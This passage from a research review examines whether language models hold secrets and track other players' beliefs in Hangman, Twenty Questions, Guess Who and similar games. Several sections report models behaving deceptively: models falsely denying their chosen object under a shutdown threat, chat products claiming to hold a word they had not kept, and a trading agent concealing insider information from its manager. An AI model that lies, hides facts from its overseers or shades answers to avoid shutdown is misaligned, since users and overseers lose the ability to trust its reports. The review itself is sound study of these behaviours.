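Shkolnikov also picked an answer at random and added it to the conversation. The models then stuck to that answer in about 99 percent of copies. When asked why they had chosen it, they gave reasons that fitted it. A convincing explanation of a choice is therefore poor evidence that the model made the choice earlier, or for the reason it gave.

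Chance can also inflate the rate of change. A model's temperature setting controls how much randomness enters its choice of words, and at any setting above zero it may give different answers to the same question. If a model gives item $i$ the probability $p_i$ on two successive turns, the chance that it names two different items is

$$1-\sum_i p_i^2.$$

A model that always gave the same one of ten numbers a 75 percent chance, and split the rest equally among the other nine, would change its answer 43 percent of the time even though its probabilities stayed the same. This rate matches GPT-4o's with numbers.

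Luo and colleagues also trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 1,009 example games. Its rate of change fell from 37 to 14 percent, but all or nearly all of its games still contained a contradiction. The training may have taught it to favour the same item whenever it reads the same list, which would make its statements more consistent without giving it a memory. The contradiction rate may be too high, since the model that judged the games was instructed to treat ambiguous cases as potential inconsistencies.

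### Hangman and a simulated patient

Baldelli and colleagues proved that an agent restricted to the public conversation cannot reliably keep an open secret. They also ran the fork test on two tasks. In Hangman, the model picks a word and a program guesses letters. In the Diagnosis Simulator, the model plays a patient with a hidden illness and the program asks about symptoms. They ran 50 games for each combination of model, task and type of memory.

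The researchers copied the conversation after four turns. In one copy, they told the model to reveal its secret. In each of the others, they asked it a yes-or-no question about one of five candidates, which were the revealed secret and four others chosen to fit the conversation so far.

In one game of Hangman, the secret was "planet" and the player had guessed D, A and T. The player could see an A in third place and a T in sixth, a pattern that also fits "quaint" and "chalet". If one copy revealed "planet", the experimenters would classify replies to these three candidates as follows.

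| Result | "planet"? | "quaint"? | "chalet"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistent | yes | no | no |
| Confirming several | yes | yes | no |
| Substitution | no | yes | no |
| Denying all | no | no | no |

A fourth kind of failure, leakage, occurs when the model has already given away the secret in the public conversation. This counts as a failure even if the model remembers the secret.

A model with no secret could still pass by luck. If it says yes to each of the five candidates independently with probability $p$, it passes with probability

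$$p(1-p)^4,$$

which is at most 8.2 percent, when $p=\tfrac15$. A model with a strong favourite could do better.

The table shows the percentage of games in which each model was self-consistent.

| Model and task | Conversation only | All hidden reasoning kept | Notes when the model chooses | Notes after every turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B, Hangman | 2 | 94 | 50 | 76 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, Hangman | 12 | 82 | 72 | 98 |
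| Qwen3 32B, Hangman | 4 | 94 | 12 | 92 |
| Qwen3 235B, Hangman | 12 | 98 | 78 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, diagnosis | 2 | 66 | 46 | 70 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, diagnosis | 26 | 54 | 50 | 96 |
| Qwen3 32B, diagnosis | 12 | 16 | 14 | 18 |
| Qwen3 235B, diagnosis | 14 | 82 | 26 | 56 |

Models that had only the conversation passed in 2 to 26 percent of games. Most of these scores are close to chance. GPT-OSS 120B's 26 percent is clearly above chance, possibly because it strongly favored one illness, sarcoidosis.

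The type of failure depended on both the model and the task. GPT-OSS 20B typically denied every candidate. GPT-OSS 120B also tended to deny every illness, but in Hangman it often confirmed several words. It made little difference when the experimenters copied the conversation. They repeated the Hangman test with GPT-OSS 120B, making the copy after two, four, six or eight turns, and the model with only the conversation passed 8 to 18 percent of the time.

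### Giving the model private notes

The last column of the table shows the results when the system always updates a set of private notes. After each reply, it makes a separate call to the model, which reads the conversation, the reply and the hidden reasoning behind it, then revises the notes. The system adds the notes to the model's instructions on the next turn, and the player never sees them. In one game, they contained the word "puzzle", the guessed letters and the number of lives left.

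With this procedure, Qwen3 235B was self-consistent in all 50 games of Hangman. Every model in the table did worse when it had to decide when to update the notes. Keeping all the hidden reasoning also worked well in most cases, but took about ten times as much text as the notes, which usually stayed under 100 tokens (words or pieces of words).

The experimenters also tried four existing memory systems, which save facts from a conversation and retrieve them later. These mostly did no better than the conversation alone. One of them, Mem0, saved facts such as the user wanting to guess the letter H, which don't help the model remember the word. Baldelli and colleagues conclude that this kind of memory cannot maintain a secret. However, Mem0 raised GPT-OSS 120B's score on diagnoses from 26 to 50 percent, which fits that conclusion poorly.

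Private notes barely helped Qwen3 32B when it played the patient. It scored between 16 and 20 percent, depending on how the procedure edited the notes. The model tended to name the illness in the public conversation. Baldelli and colleagues suspect this came from its training to be open and helpful, though they didn't test this. Forgetting was probably not the main problem, since the model scored only 16 percent even with all its reasoning available. A low score can therefore mean that a model remembers its secret but fails to keep it private.

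A high score shows that the model can preserve a secret and use it to answer questions, but not that the model tracks what the player has worked out.

### From "galaxy" to "jungle"

Baldelli and colleagues also played short games of Hangman in three commercial chat products on November 25, 2025. Gemini 3 displayed a summary of its reasoning, which gave the secret word as "galaxy". When the user asked whether the word contained an A, the new summary gave the word as "jungle", and Gemini replied that there was no A. It had apparently chosen a word on the first turn but not retained it for the second.

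GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also claimed to have a word and answered the question about the letter. The user then asked all three models to be completely honest about whether the word was written anywhere they could see, and to admit it if it wasn't. All three said it wasn't, and GPT-5.1 described its earlier claim as role-play. None of them had mentioned the problem before that. These admissions are weak evidence of honesty, because the user's message had asked for them if the models couldn't see the word.

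Whether the original claim was a lie depends on the definition. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* calls such a claim a false statement by the assistant about its own state, even if unintentional. Shkolnikov defines deceit more narrowly, as misrepresenting what the system knows with the intent to mislead someone and achieve an objective. A model that writes "I've thought of a word" because that is the usual reply can make a false statement without being deceitful by this definition.

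### Denying every candidate without a motive

A model that denies every candidate may seem to be hiding something, but models often do this when they have nothing to gain. In another experiment from *LLMs Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory*, models had to think of a number from 1 to 10. Separate copies then received the question "Is the number you're thinking of 1?", and so on up to 10. If a model has one number in mind and answers truthfully, its probabilities of saying yes must add up to 1:

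$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes to } i) = 1.$$

Many of the 17 models never said yes to any number, so their total was zero. The experimenters had not threatened the models or offered them a reward for hiding the number.

The models may have been giving the most likely answer to each question. If a model has not chosen a number and treats all ten as equally likely, "no" has a 90 percent chance of being right for each one. A model that always gives the more likely answer will then answer "no" to all ten questions, although each answer looks reasonable by itself.

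A total of 1 wouldn't prove that a model had chosen a number, either. A model that independently said yes to each of the ten numbers with a 10 percent chance would have the same total, but it would deny all ten in about 35 percent of games ($0.9^{10}$). Experimenters therefore need to compare the replies within each game as well as the averages.

### Threatening a model with shutdown

*Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026) used the fork test to look for deception. Each model received a list of three to five related objects, such as a spoon, a fork and a knife, and had to secretly choose one and keep it for the whole game. After some questions about the object's properties, the experimenters copied the conversation and asked each copy about a different object that still fitted the answers. They counted a game as deceptive if every copy said no.

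The instructions came in three versions. One contained only the rules. Another added that the model would lose if it answered "yes" when the user asked about its selected object. The third included a threat that the model would be "immediately terminated and shut down" if it lost. The table shows how often each model denied every object.

| Instructions | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Qwen-3-235B |
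|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Definition of losing | 0% | 1.28% | 0.32% |
| Threat of shutdown | 0% | 26.72% | 42.00% |

These results are good evidence that the threat changed how Gemini and Qwen answered. The experimenters set the temperature to zero and used the same objects in every condition. Forgetting or guessing alone would not explain the increase in denials, because neither model ever denied every object when the instructions contained only the rules.

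The reason for the change is less certain, because the experiment had no condition with an equally alarming sentence that gave the model no reason to say no. The threat may have disrupted the models' answers in some other way. The threat as printed also doesn't define losing. If the experimenters didn't add the definition from the other condition, the models had to work out what would get them shut down.

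The size of the effect also varied widely between lists. Under the threat, Qwen denied every object in 17 percent of games with vehicles or clothing and 83 percent with cutlery, although there were only six cutlery games. The 300 games in each condition came from ten lists, with the objects in every possible order. The list of five planets accounted for 120 of those games, so it had a large influence on the averages.

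### Lying or switching objects?

These models had a written record of their choice, unlike the models in Hangman that had only the public conversation. In every reply they had to state the selected object, then their reasoning, and then the answer, and each copy of the conversation included the earlier selections and reasoning. The model could therefore look up its object, but it had to state the object again in each copy and could name a different one.

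Suppose a model has written "fork" throughout the game. It could deny every object in at least two ways.

| Question to the copy | If the model lies | If the model switches |
|---|---|---|
| Is it the spoon? | writes "fork", says no | writes "fork", says no |
| Is it the fork? | writes "fork", says no | writes "knife", says no |
| Is it the knife? | writes "fork", says no | writes "fork", says no |

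Marioriyad and colleagues would count both cases as deception. A model that writes "fork" and then denies that its object is the fork contradicts itself within a single reply, which is strong evidence that it answered falsely on purpose. A model that switches to the knife breaks the rule about keeping its object, but its answer matches what it has just written. It may be cheating to avoid a loss, but that is different from lying about its current choice.

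The replies contain the evidence needed to distinguish these cases, but Marioriyad and colleagues do not report comparing the selected objects across copies. They interpret denial of every object as a refusal to acknowledge an earlier choice, but do not show that each copy still held that choice. The models' written reasoning before each answer could also show whether they mentioned the threat or planned to switch.

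GPT-4o's score of zero is also limited, because the measure detects only games in which every copy says no. A model that said yes to every object would score zero too. Marioriyad and colleagues describe GPT-4o as perfectly faithful, but to establish that, they would have to show that in each game it confirmed the object it had chosen and no others.

Even a clear lie in this game would be weak evidence of theory of mind. Under the rule about losing, the danger comes from saying "yes", so a model can protect itself by avoiding that word without considering what the user believes. The prompt also supplies the motive, and Shkolnikov warns that acting on a goal from the prompt doesn't show that the model developed a deceptive goal of its own.

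### Does it matter what the other person knows?

Another of Shkolnikov's experiments comes closer to testing theory of mind, although it isn't a guessing game. The model plays Alpha, a trading system that has received a secret tip about a merger and traded on it. Its manager, Amy, then asks whether it had inside information. In one version, Amy knows only what Alpha reports, while in the other she has already received the message with the tip.

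Lying can mislead Amy only if she doesn't already know the truth. When the answer had no effect on Alpha's profits, Gemma's preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher if Amy was uninformed, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. Shkolnikov measured the models' probabilities for each answer, so random sampling of answers cannot explain these differences. A model that simply avoided admissions should show the same preference whether or not Amy knew the truth.

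The effect depended heavily on the wording of the question. Amy's knowledge changed the preference by 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when an honest answer was "yes", but by only 8 points and 1 point when it was "no". A follow-up experiment couldn't establish whether the models were responding to the chance of changing Amy's beliefs. The prompt also stated what Amy knew, so the models didn't have to track her knowledge over several turns, as an answerer in Twenty Questions must.

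An experimenter could make this comparison in a guessing game by writing the secret object into the model's private instructions. In half the games, the conversation would show that the questioner had already seen the object. The model would lose points only if its answer helped the questioner discover the object, so it could say "yes" without penalty to a questioner who already knew. If the model then lied only to uninformed questioners, neither forgetting nor a general reluctance to say "yes" could explain the false answers.

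## Is good play belief tracking or pattern matching?

A player can win by tracking beliefs or by matching patterns, so experimenters have to change something that would matter only to a player who tracks beliefs. Models from 2024 and early 2025 mostly did badly on these tests. Some newer models pass several of them, but many models are still worse at acting on a belief than at stating it. Nearly all the evidence comes from games other than Guess Who and Twenty Questions.

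### Playing well without tracking anything

Suppose a questioner prepares five questions for a 24-face game of Guess Who. Each question lists twelve names and asks whether the mystery character is among them, and no two faces appear on exactly the same lists. The five answers together identify the character, so the questioner gains an average of 0.92 bits per question, out of a possible 1. Yet the questioner can ignore the answers until all five have arrived. A scorer who looked only at the questions would see excellent play and couldn't tell that the player wasn't updating anything.

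Very simple programs can also beat language models at a game that seems to call for theory of mind. In *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, Andrei Lupu, Timon Willi and Jakob Foerster adapt a board game for three players. Alice and Bob share four numbered secret words. Each turn, Alice receives a code of three different numbers and gives a hint for each, hoping that Bob will work out the code and that Eve, who is listening, will not. Eve doesn't know the words, but she sees all the earlier hints and codes.

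The program that plays Alice picks each hint from the 16 words closest in meaning to the secret word, according to a table of word statistics. The program that plays Bob matches each hint to the nearest secret word. Neither program tracks anyone's beliefs, but pairs of these programs outplayed every pair of language models in the main comparison because both programs used the same table. When people gave the hints, the programs misread them and lost all ten games, while human partners had won four of the ten.

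Experiments in which one model plays both questioner and answerer have a similar weakness. The two copies may understand each other because they make the same associations, so a good result wouldn't show that either had considered what the other knew.

Hu and colleagues trace much of the dispute about theory of mind in models to two meanings of the term. Some researchers mean that a model gives the same answers as people, and others mean that it reaches them by the same computation. A lookup table of products, for example, gives the right answer for every pair of numbers it lists without multiplying anything. Most claims that models have theory of mind are based on matching answers, while most denials are based on signs that the computation differs, so both sides can be right about the same model.

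Hu and colleagues want tests to focus on the computation, but psychologists disagree about which computation people use. People may apply a theory of how beliefs cause actions, imagine themselves in the other person's place, or link visible cues directly to mental states.

A guessing game makes belief tracking easier to define. Ben tracks Nora's knowledge if he keeps a representation of which faces she has left, updates it with each answer and uses it when it is relevant to his move. A model could do this very differently from a human and still be tracking beliefs. The model would be pattern matching if it produced suitable moves only because the situation resembled games or text in its training data.

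### Four controls

Each of the following changes to Guess Who would help to separate the two explanations.

| Control | What the experimenter does | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| No other mind | has the model filter a table of faces using the same answers, with no opponent | whether the deduction itself is too hard |
| New rules or items | invents new faces or changes the penalty for a wrong guess | whether the model is repeating familiar moves |
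| Changed history | turns one earlier "no" into a "yes" | whether the model updates what the other player knows |
| Belief against action | asks a copy of the conversation which faces the opponent has left | whether the move fits the stated belief |

Changing the penalty for a wrong guess is a convenient test because it reverses a player's best move when the player has eight candidates left and the opponent has two. A model that has learned to gamble whenever it is behind will choose the wrong move in one of the two versions.

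Changing the earlier answers in a game tests whether the answerer tracks the guesser's remaining candidates. Nora is left with Anita and Sam if Ben has said that his character has no hat, and with Claire and Maria if he has said that it has one. A model in Ben's place that lists the same candidates for her in both versions is not tracking them.

A control can also unintentionally make a task harder. In one story that Hu and colleagues discuss, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside. Several models correctly said that she would expect chocolate. When testers made the bag transparent, the models still said chocolate. This failure doesn't prove that they had merely learned the pattern of the story, because people also did worse on the altered stories, though not as badly as the models. A reader may understand beliefs but fail to connect "transparent" with what Sam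 can see. Hu and colleagues recommend measuring such extra demands separately and testing people on the same items.

New items also become less useful as tests once a company has trained on them. In what Hu and colleagues call "training away," the company adds each failed example to the training data, and the next version of the model passes it without using a better method. They recommend testing openly available models, whose weights stay fixed during the research.

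### More events or more changes of belief?

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (Ackerman, 2026) applies several of these controls to an original game, which models are less likely to have seen in training. The model and its teammate, B, play against C and D. A short story describes who puts which object where and who leaves the room, then names a player who will have to say what is in one of the containers. The model can tell a player the contents, ask a player about them, or pass. A team gains one point for a correct answer and loses half a point for telling or asking.

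In one story, B puts an apple in the bag and leaves. D then moves the apple to a box and puts a ball in the bag. If B will be asked about the bag, the model should pay to tell B about the ball. If B instead stays and sees the switch, the model should pass. A model that always told B or always passed would be right half the time.

Ackerman tested 28 models and ten people. He reports that models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance when they had to answer without reasoning first. Some newer models matched people at judging what others knew, and the best models were nearly perfect when they could reason.

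The most useful comparison tested extra events separately from extra changes of belief. One set of stories added events that didn't affect anyone's beliefs. Another had the same number of events as its comparison set but more changes of belief. For instance, moving an object away and back while the teammate is outside makes the teammate's belief false and then true again. For models answering without reasoning, extra events had small and inconsistent effects on accuracy, while extra changes of belief lowered it.

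We would expect this result from a model that tracks beliefs but can handle only a limited number of changes. Pattern matching could also explain it, since stories in which a belief becomes false and then true again may be rarer in training data. Still, the result is better evidence of tracking than a high score, because it shows that the number of belief changes matters separately from story length.

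In Guess Who, nearly every answer changes what the questioner knows. If the effect carries over, the model answering questions should get worse at listing the questioner's remaining candidates as the game goes on, even if adding small talk makes no difference. The effect may be smaller there because truthful answers only remove candidates, whereas beliefs in Ackerman's stories can switch back and forth.

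Ackerman also checked whether the models understood the game. One control replaced the story with a list of what each player knew. Another kept the story but replaced the choice of action with a direct question about someone's knowledge or belief. The table gives the average accuracy, without reasoning, of models that had shown at least partial success.

| What the model had to judge | Action, given the story | Action, given the list | Direct question |
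|---|---|---|---|
| Its own knowledge | 53.2% | 91.9% | 61.5% |
| Its teammate's knowledge | 89.3% | 98.1% | 95.0% |
| Its teammate's true or false belief | 64.3% | 97.4% | 99.7% |

The direct question in the last row covered only false beliefs. The models could say what the teammate wrongly believed, and they chose well when the list showed who believed what. They had trouble working out the belief and acting on it in a single step. Their most common mistake was to tell the teammate something the teammate already knew.

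The first row shows a different weakness. The models tended to act as if they still knew the contents after their own character had left the room, even though the contents might have changed. A questioner in Guess Who is less likely to make this mistake, because the rules make clear that it doesn't know the other player's card.

### Same words, different knowledge

The word-matching game of Rocca and colleagues changes only what the players know. In a third condition, neither player knows the other's profession. If a tailor and a surgeon then have to choose among "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches", Rocca and colleagues expect both to choose "bicycle", the only word that favours no profession.

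In this condition, most models agreed on the expected word in only 10 to 30 percent of games, even when prompted to think about what the other player knew. Without this instruction they almost always failed, usually because at least one player picked the word for its own profession. Gemini 3.1 Pro also struggled without it, despite being nearly perfect in the other two conditions.

A model that relies only on associations between words can succeed when both professions are known, but not in all three conditions. In their written reasoning, weaker models often discussed their partner's knowledge but contradicted the prompt, for example by assuming that the partner knew something it didn't. In other games, they described both players' knowledge correctly and still failed to coordinate.

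These results need some caution. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the ten scenarios, judged the reasoning, and was also the most successful player. No people played, so it is unclear how many would think of "bicycle". The mistake about a partner's knowledge is still relevant to Guess Who, because an answerer who makes it could misread a question that refers to the faces the questioner has left.

### Finding out what someone knows

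In the word game, the prompt states who knows what. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Overmark and colleagues, 2025) compared this with a situation in which the player has to find out. The player tries to persuade a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, for example the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The target likes some of these effects, dislikes others and knows only some of the facts.

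The persuader knows all nine facts, and the target is missing four of them. Revealing two particular facts wins the target over, but revealing everything makes the target choose a different proposal. The persuader can see what the target knows and wants in one condition and has to ask in the other.

OpenAI's o1-preview did much better than people when it could see the answers, but worse when it had to ask for them. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with a later model, o3. The target was a program that answered questions truthfully but never volunteered information.

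| Persuader | Target's knowledge and wishes hidden | Shown |
|---|---|---|
| People | 29% | 22% |
| o3 | 6% | 65% |

Someone who revealed facts at random would succeed at most about 7.5 percent of the time. When the information was hidden, o3 asked fewer questions than people (4.7 per game against 6.1) and revealed about twice as many facts (5.3 against 2.5). It often acted before it had learned enough about the target.

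This condition resembles Twenty Questions, except that the hidden item is partly another player's state of mind. The experiment could add a control in which the persuader has to discover a machine's settings before choosing which two switches to press. If o3 failed at that too, its problem would be with gathering information before acting, and would have little to do with reasoning about minds. Moore and colleagues list multi-step planning and working memory among the possible explanations.

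A second experiment shows that success can be misleading. When people played the target, using preferences assigned by the experimenters, o3 succeeded in 51 percent of the hidden games and human persuaders in 34 percent. With only 43 and 44 games, the difference could be due to chance, but o3 clearly did far better than it had against the program. People can give away information without being asked, and rhetoric can sway them. Similarly, a model may win Twenty Questions partly because a helpful person adds hints or hesitates before a misleading answer.

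### How deeply does the opponent think?

GPT-5 has done well in a more demanding test, in which the opponent's depth of reasoning changes. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), people and models played rock-paper-scissors against three kinds of program. The simplest did not model the player, the next tried to predict the player's move, and the deepest also allowed for the player's attempts to predict its move. The best response is to reason one level deeper than the program.

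GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three programs and was the only player whose scores rose as the programs became more sophisticated. People's scores fell slightly, and those of DeepSeek's chat model fell steeply. Sohail and colleagues fitted a mathematical model to the moves to estimate what level each player was responding to. GPT-5's moves fitted the right level against every program, while people's moves clearly did so only against the simplest one.

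This is good evidence that GPT-5 adapted its play to the opponent, an ability called functional theory of mind that many older models lacked in the rock-paper-scissors experiments of Riemer and colleagues. It is weaker evidence that GPT-5 represented the opponent's beliefs, because each program followed a fixed rule, and a player who works out the rule can beat the program without thinking of it as having beliefs. The estimates also left out the 45 percent of rounds in which the fitted model did not favour any level strongly enough. Among players who adapted, those who adapted more often did not score significantly higher.

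The test conditions favoured GPT-5 over people. GPT-5 could reread the last ten rounds and had no time limit, while people had to remember earlier rounds and had three seconds per move. Each copy of GPT-5 also faced only one program, while people had to notice when their opponent changed. In another game, in which an employee decides whether to work and an employer decides whether to inspect, GPT-5 earned about as much as people.

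The employee game also showed that models can play better without predicting their opponent well. When prompted to predict the employer's choice before each move, Gemini 2.0 Flash raised its average payoff from 14.2 to 22.4, although its predictions were worse than guessing. DeepSeek's rose from 18.0 to 25.1 with predictions no better than chance. Without that prompt, DeepSeek had chosen to work in only about 1 percent of rounds, so it may have gained simply by becoming less predictable.

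A model's written reasoning can help distinguish such cases. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could infer from samples of their opponents' play how deeply those opponents reasoned. The models that reached greater depths more often reasoned explicitly about what the opponents believed, and accuracy was higher when they did. This correlation may not be causal, since easier problems, for example, could lead to both clearer reasoning and better answers.

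The fixed programs most resemble a Twenty Questions answerer who always chooses secrets the same way, such as by avoiding items that the usual opening question would find. A questioner could learn this habit over many games. Within one game against a truthful answerer, judging how deeply an opponent reasons would rarely affect which question is best.

### Does the model act on what it says?

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) compares how models act with how they answer questions on matched tasks. In the acting task, a model had a goal such as making Liam believe that Ava is in the break room when she isn't. It could achieve this by bringing both of them into the room, sending Liam away and then moving Ava. In the matching question task, it read a story in which these things happened and answered questions about who believed what.

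On tasks involving false beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about eight times as high when answering questions as when acting. Slater and colleagues found no significant difference between answering and acting for GPT-5. GPT-5 completed about 80 percent of the 600 action tasks and was the only one of six models to outperform people.

As a control, the experiment also placed the same goals in new settings, including a hospital, a hotel, a military base, a government building and a wedding reception. Changing the setting should not affect a player who tracks beliefs. GPT-5's success varied more with the setting than people's did, so its performance may depend partly on familiar details. However, people used a visual click-and-drag display, which may have made the setting less noticeable to them.

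Lupu and colleagues compared models' beliefs with their actions in Decrypto by asking models playing Alice to predict Eve's guess after giving hints. Most models predicted that Eve would guess the code correctly on nearly every turn, although she did so only about 52 percent of the time. They even predicted this on the first turn, when Eve has no earlier hints and can only pick one of 24 codes at random. The models seem to have reasoned as if Eve knew the secret words, as Alice does, even when the prompt stressed that Eve didn't. If a model really expected Eve to guess the code, it should have chosen different hints.

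Only Llama 3.1 70B avoided this mistake, and it also did slightly better than newer reasoning models on two tests adapted from child psychology. In the original tests, a child finds pencils in a sweet box and must say what they first thought was inside, or what another child would think. In the Decrypto version, Eve guesses the four secret words. In separate prompts, she is then told the words and asked either what she had thought they were or what a second eavesdropper would think.

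In the easy version, the model passed if it gave any answer other than the true words, and most models did well. In the strict version, it had to repeat its original guess, and no model did so more than 10 percent of the time. The strict version is harder than the children's task because a child can remember having expected sweets, while each prompt to the model was independent, so it could not see its first guess and had to work out what it would have guessed. A failure may therefore reflect missing memory more than a misunderstanding of belief.

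The newer models in this comparison were OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now well behind the leading models. The result shows that better general reasoning did not automatically bring better scores on these tests, but it is weak evidence about current models. The perspective test would be easy to adapt to Guess Who. A model that knows Ben's card is Sam could be asked to predict Nora's next guess. If it expected her to name Sam while she still had four faces left, it would be confusing her knowledge with its own.

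### Several questions about the same belief

A model that keeps one account of what a person knows should answer consistently however the question is asked. FANToM, a 2023 benchmark by Kim and colleagues, tests this with conversations in which people leave and return. The model may have to say what an absent person believes, list everyone who could answer a question, or list everyone who has heard a certain fact. Under FANToM's strictest score, a model passes a conversation only if it answers every question correctly.

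Models now commonly score high on single questions when given suitable help. *Mind the Perspective* (2026) reports up to 97.53 percent on 324 belief questions when models are made to reason through each person's perspective. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) uses a method with three model calls and a verification step. With this method, GPT-4o scored 80.0 percent on questions about who knows what, compared with 74.7 percent without verification. *Algorithmic Primitives* treats the strict score as a separate test of consistency.

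Leading models from 2026 pass over 60 percent of conversations on the strict score, compared with 12.3 percent for GPT-4 in 2023, but they still do worse than people. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the samples and grading methods differed. Some remaining errors occur because a model confuses what different people know, such as by assuming that someone who joined late had heard the earlier conversation. Others occur because a model is too cautious and leaves a person off the list who never explicitly confirmed hearing something.

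An experimenter could ask similar pairs of questions of a model playing the answerer in Guess Who. If the model says that Nora has only Anita and Sam left, it should also say that she has ruled out Maria. Contradictory answers would suggest that the model worked out each reply separately. If the answers were consistent, the model might have tracked Nora's remaining candidates during the game, or it might have reconstructed them from the transcript when asked.

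### Reading a belief from activations

Researchers can look for a belief inside a model without asking about it. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small program that learns to predict something from these numbers. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, used probes on three open models in repeated two-choice games, a form of poker and The Chameleon. Their method has four steps:

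1. The model plays many games in which the researchers know the hidden fact, such as an opponent's card.
2. They record the activations from a middle layer just before the model chooses its move.
3. They train a probe to predict the hidden fact from the activations, without changing the model.
4. They test the probe on games that it has not seen.

For a fact with two possible values, a standard linear probe calculates

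$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}},$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ contains a weight for each number in it, and $b$ is a constant. Training sets $w$ and $b$ so that $\hat p$ is high when the fact is true and low when it is false. Sobotka and colleagues kept their probes this simple so that the probe would not do the reasoning for the model.

In four of five comparisons, the probes were more accurate than the model's answer to a direct question. A poor answer therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks the relevant information. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, for which the researchers had to use a method other than their usual trained probes.

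The beliefs that probes read from the models became less accurate when they required more steps of reasoning. In 800 two-choice games, the models had to work out which of two types of opponent they were facing. Probes on the larger models were right more than 75 percent of the time when the types differed only in how often they chose each action. Accuracy fell below 65 percent when the types also behaved differently in "red" and "blue" rounds, and was sometimes close to chance (50 percent) when the models had to work out each type's behaviour from a table of payoffs.

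The beliefs also responded less well to evidence as the games went on. For two possible hidden items $s$ and $s'$, an ideal player who hears the answer $a_t$ should change the logarithm of their odds by

$$\log\frac{b_t(s)}{b_t(s')}-\log\frac{b_{t-1}(s)}{b_{t-1}(s')}=\log\frac{P(a_t\mid s)}{P(a_t\mid s')},$$

where $b_t(s)$ is the probability of $s$ after turn $t$. If one answer in ten is wrong, any answer that fits $s$ but not $s'$ should add $\log 9$, whether it comes on the second turn or the twentieth. Sobotka and colleagues measured how closely the changes in the models' beliefs followed the ideal ones. In the two-choice games, the correlation fell to less than half its initial value by round 10. In poker and The Chameleon, this took only three turns.

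A questioner with the same weakness would give later answers too little weight. That could help explain why some models ask informative questions in Guess Who but fail to use all the answers when they guess. Nobody has shown that the cause is the same. A questioner that writes out its reasoning may also avoid the problem by listing the remaining candidates.

All of these probes targeted facts about the game (an opponent's habits, a card, a secret word or the chameleon's identity), not beliefs about another player's beliefs. A similar probe in Guess Who might show that a questioner tracks its candidates, but it would not show whether an answerer follows the questioner's progress.

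### Does the model use the belief?

A probe can succeed even if the model never uses the information it finds, because the model's activations may carry traces of evidence from the transcript without those traces affecting its next move. In Guess Who, a probe that seems to detect "Maria is ruled out" may have learned only to detect a question about hats followed by "no". Testing it on games in which a different question ruled her out would help exclude that explanation.

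To find out whether a belief affects the model's choices, researchers have to change the belief. Sobotka and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's weights $w$ to the activations, which pushed the model towards believing, for example, that its opponent held a strong card. They then checked whether the model's moves became more like those it made when the opponent really held one.

The push had a limited effect. In the two-choice games, it moved the model's choices in the expected direction in around 70 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent by chance. For the small model gpt-oss 20B in poker, the result was close to chance. Writing the same belief into the prompt influenced the moves more but did not consistently improve the score.

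One reason for the gap between belief and action was that Llama 3.1 70B favoured the first option. When the best reply to the opponent was listed first in the prompt, the model often gave it a probability above 90 percent. When the best reply was listed second, the model gave it a much lower probability, even if its internal belief clearly favoured that action. Stating the belief in the prompt reduced this bias. A model that names characters in Guess Who might also favour names near the top of the list, which experimenters can detect by shuffling the names.

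The same kind of intervention could test second-order beliefs. Suppose a model holds Sam's card and its answers have left Nora with Anita and Sam. A probe might find activations that correspond to the faces she has left. The experimenter could push these towards a state in which she also has Claire, then ask as Nora, "Of the faces I have left, is yours the only one with glasses?" If the answer changed from "yes" to "no", and pushing in unrelated directions did not change it, that would be strong evidence that the model uses a representation of Nora's knowledge. An unchanged answer would be harder to interpret, because the model may store that knowledge in a form that the probe missed.
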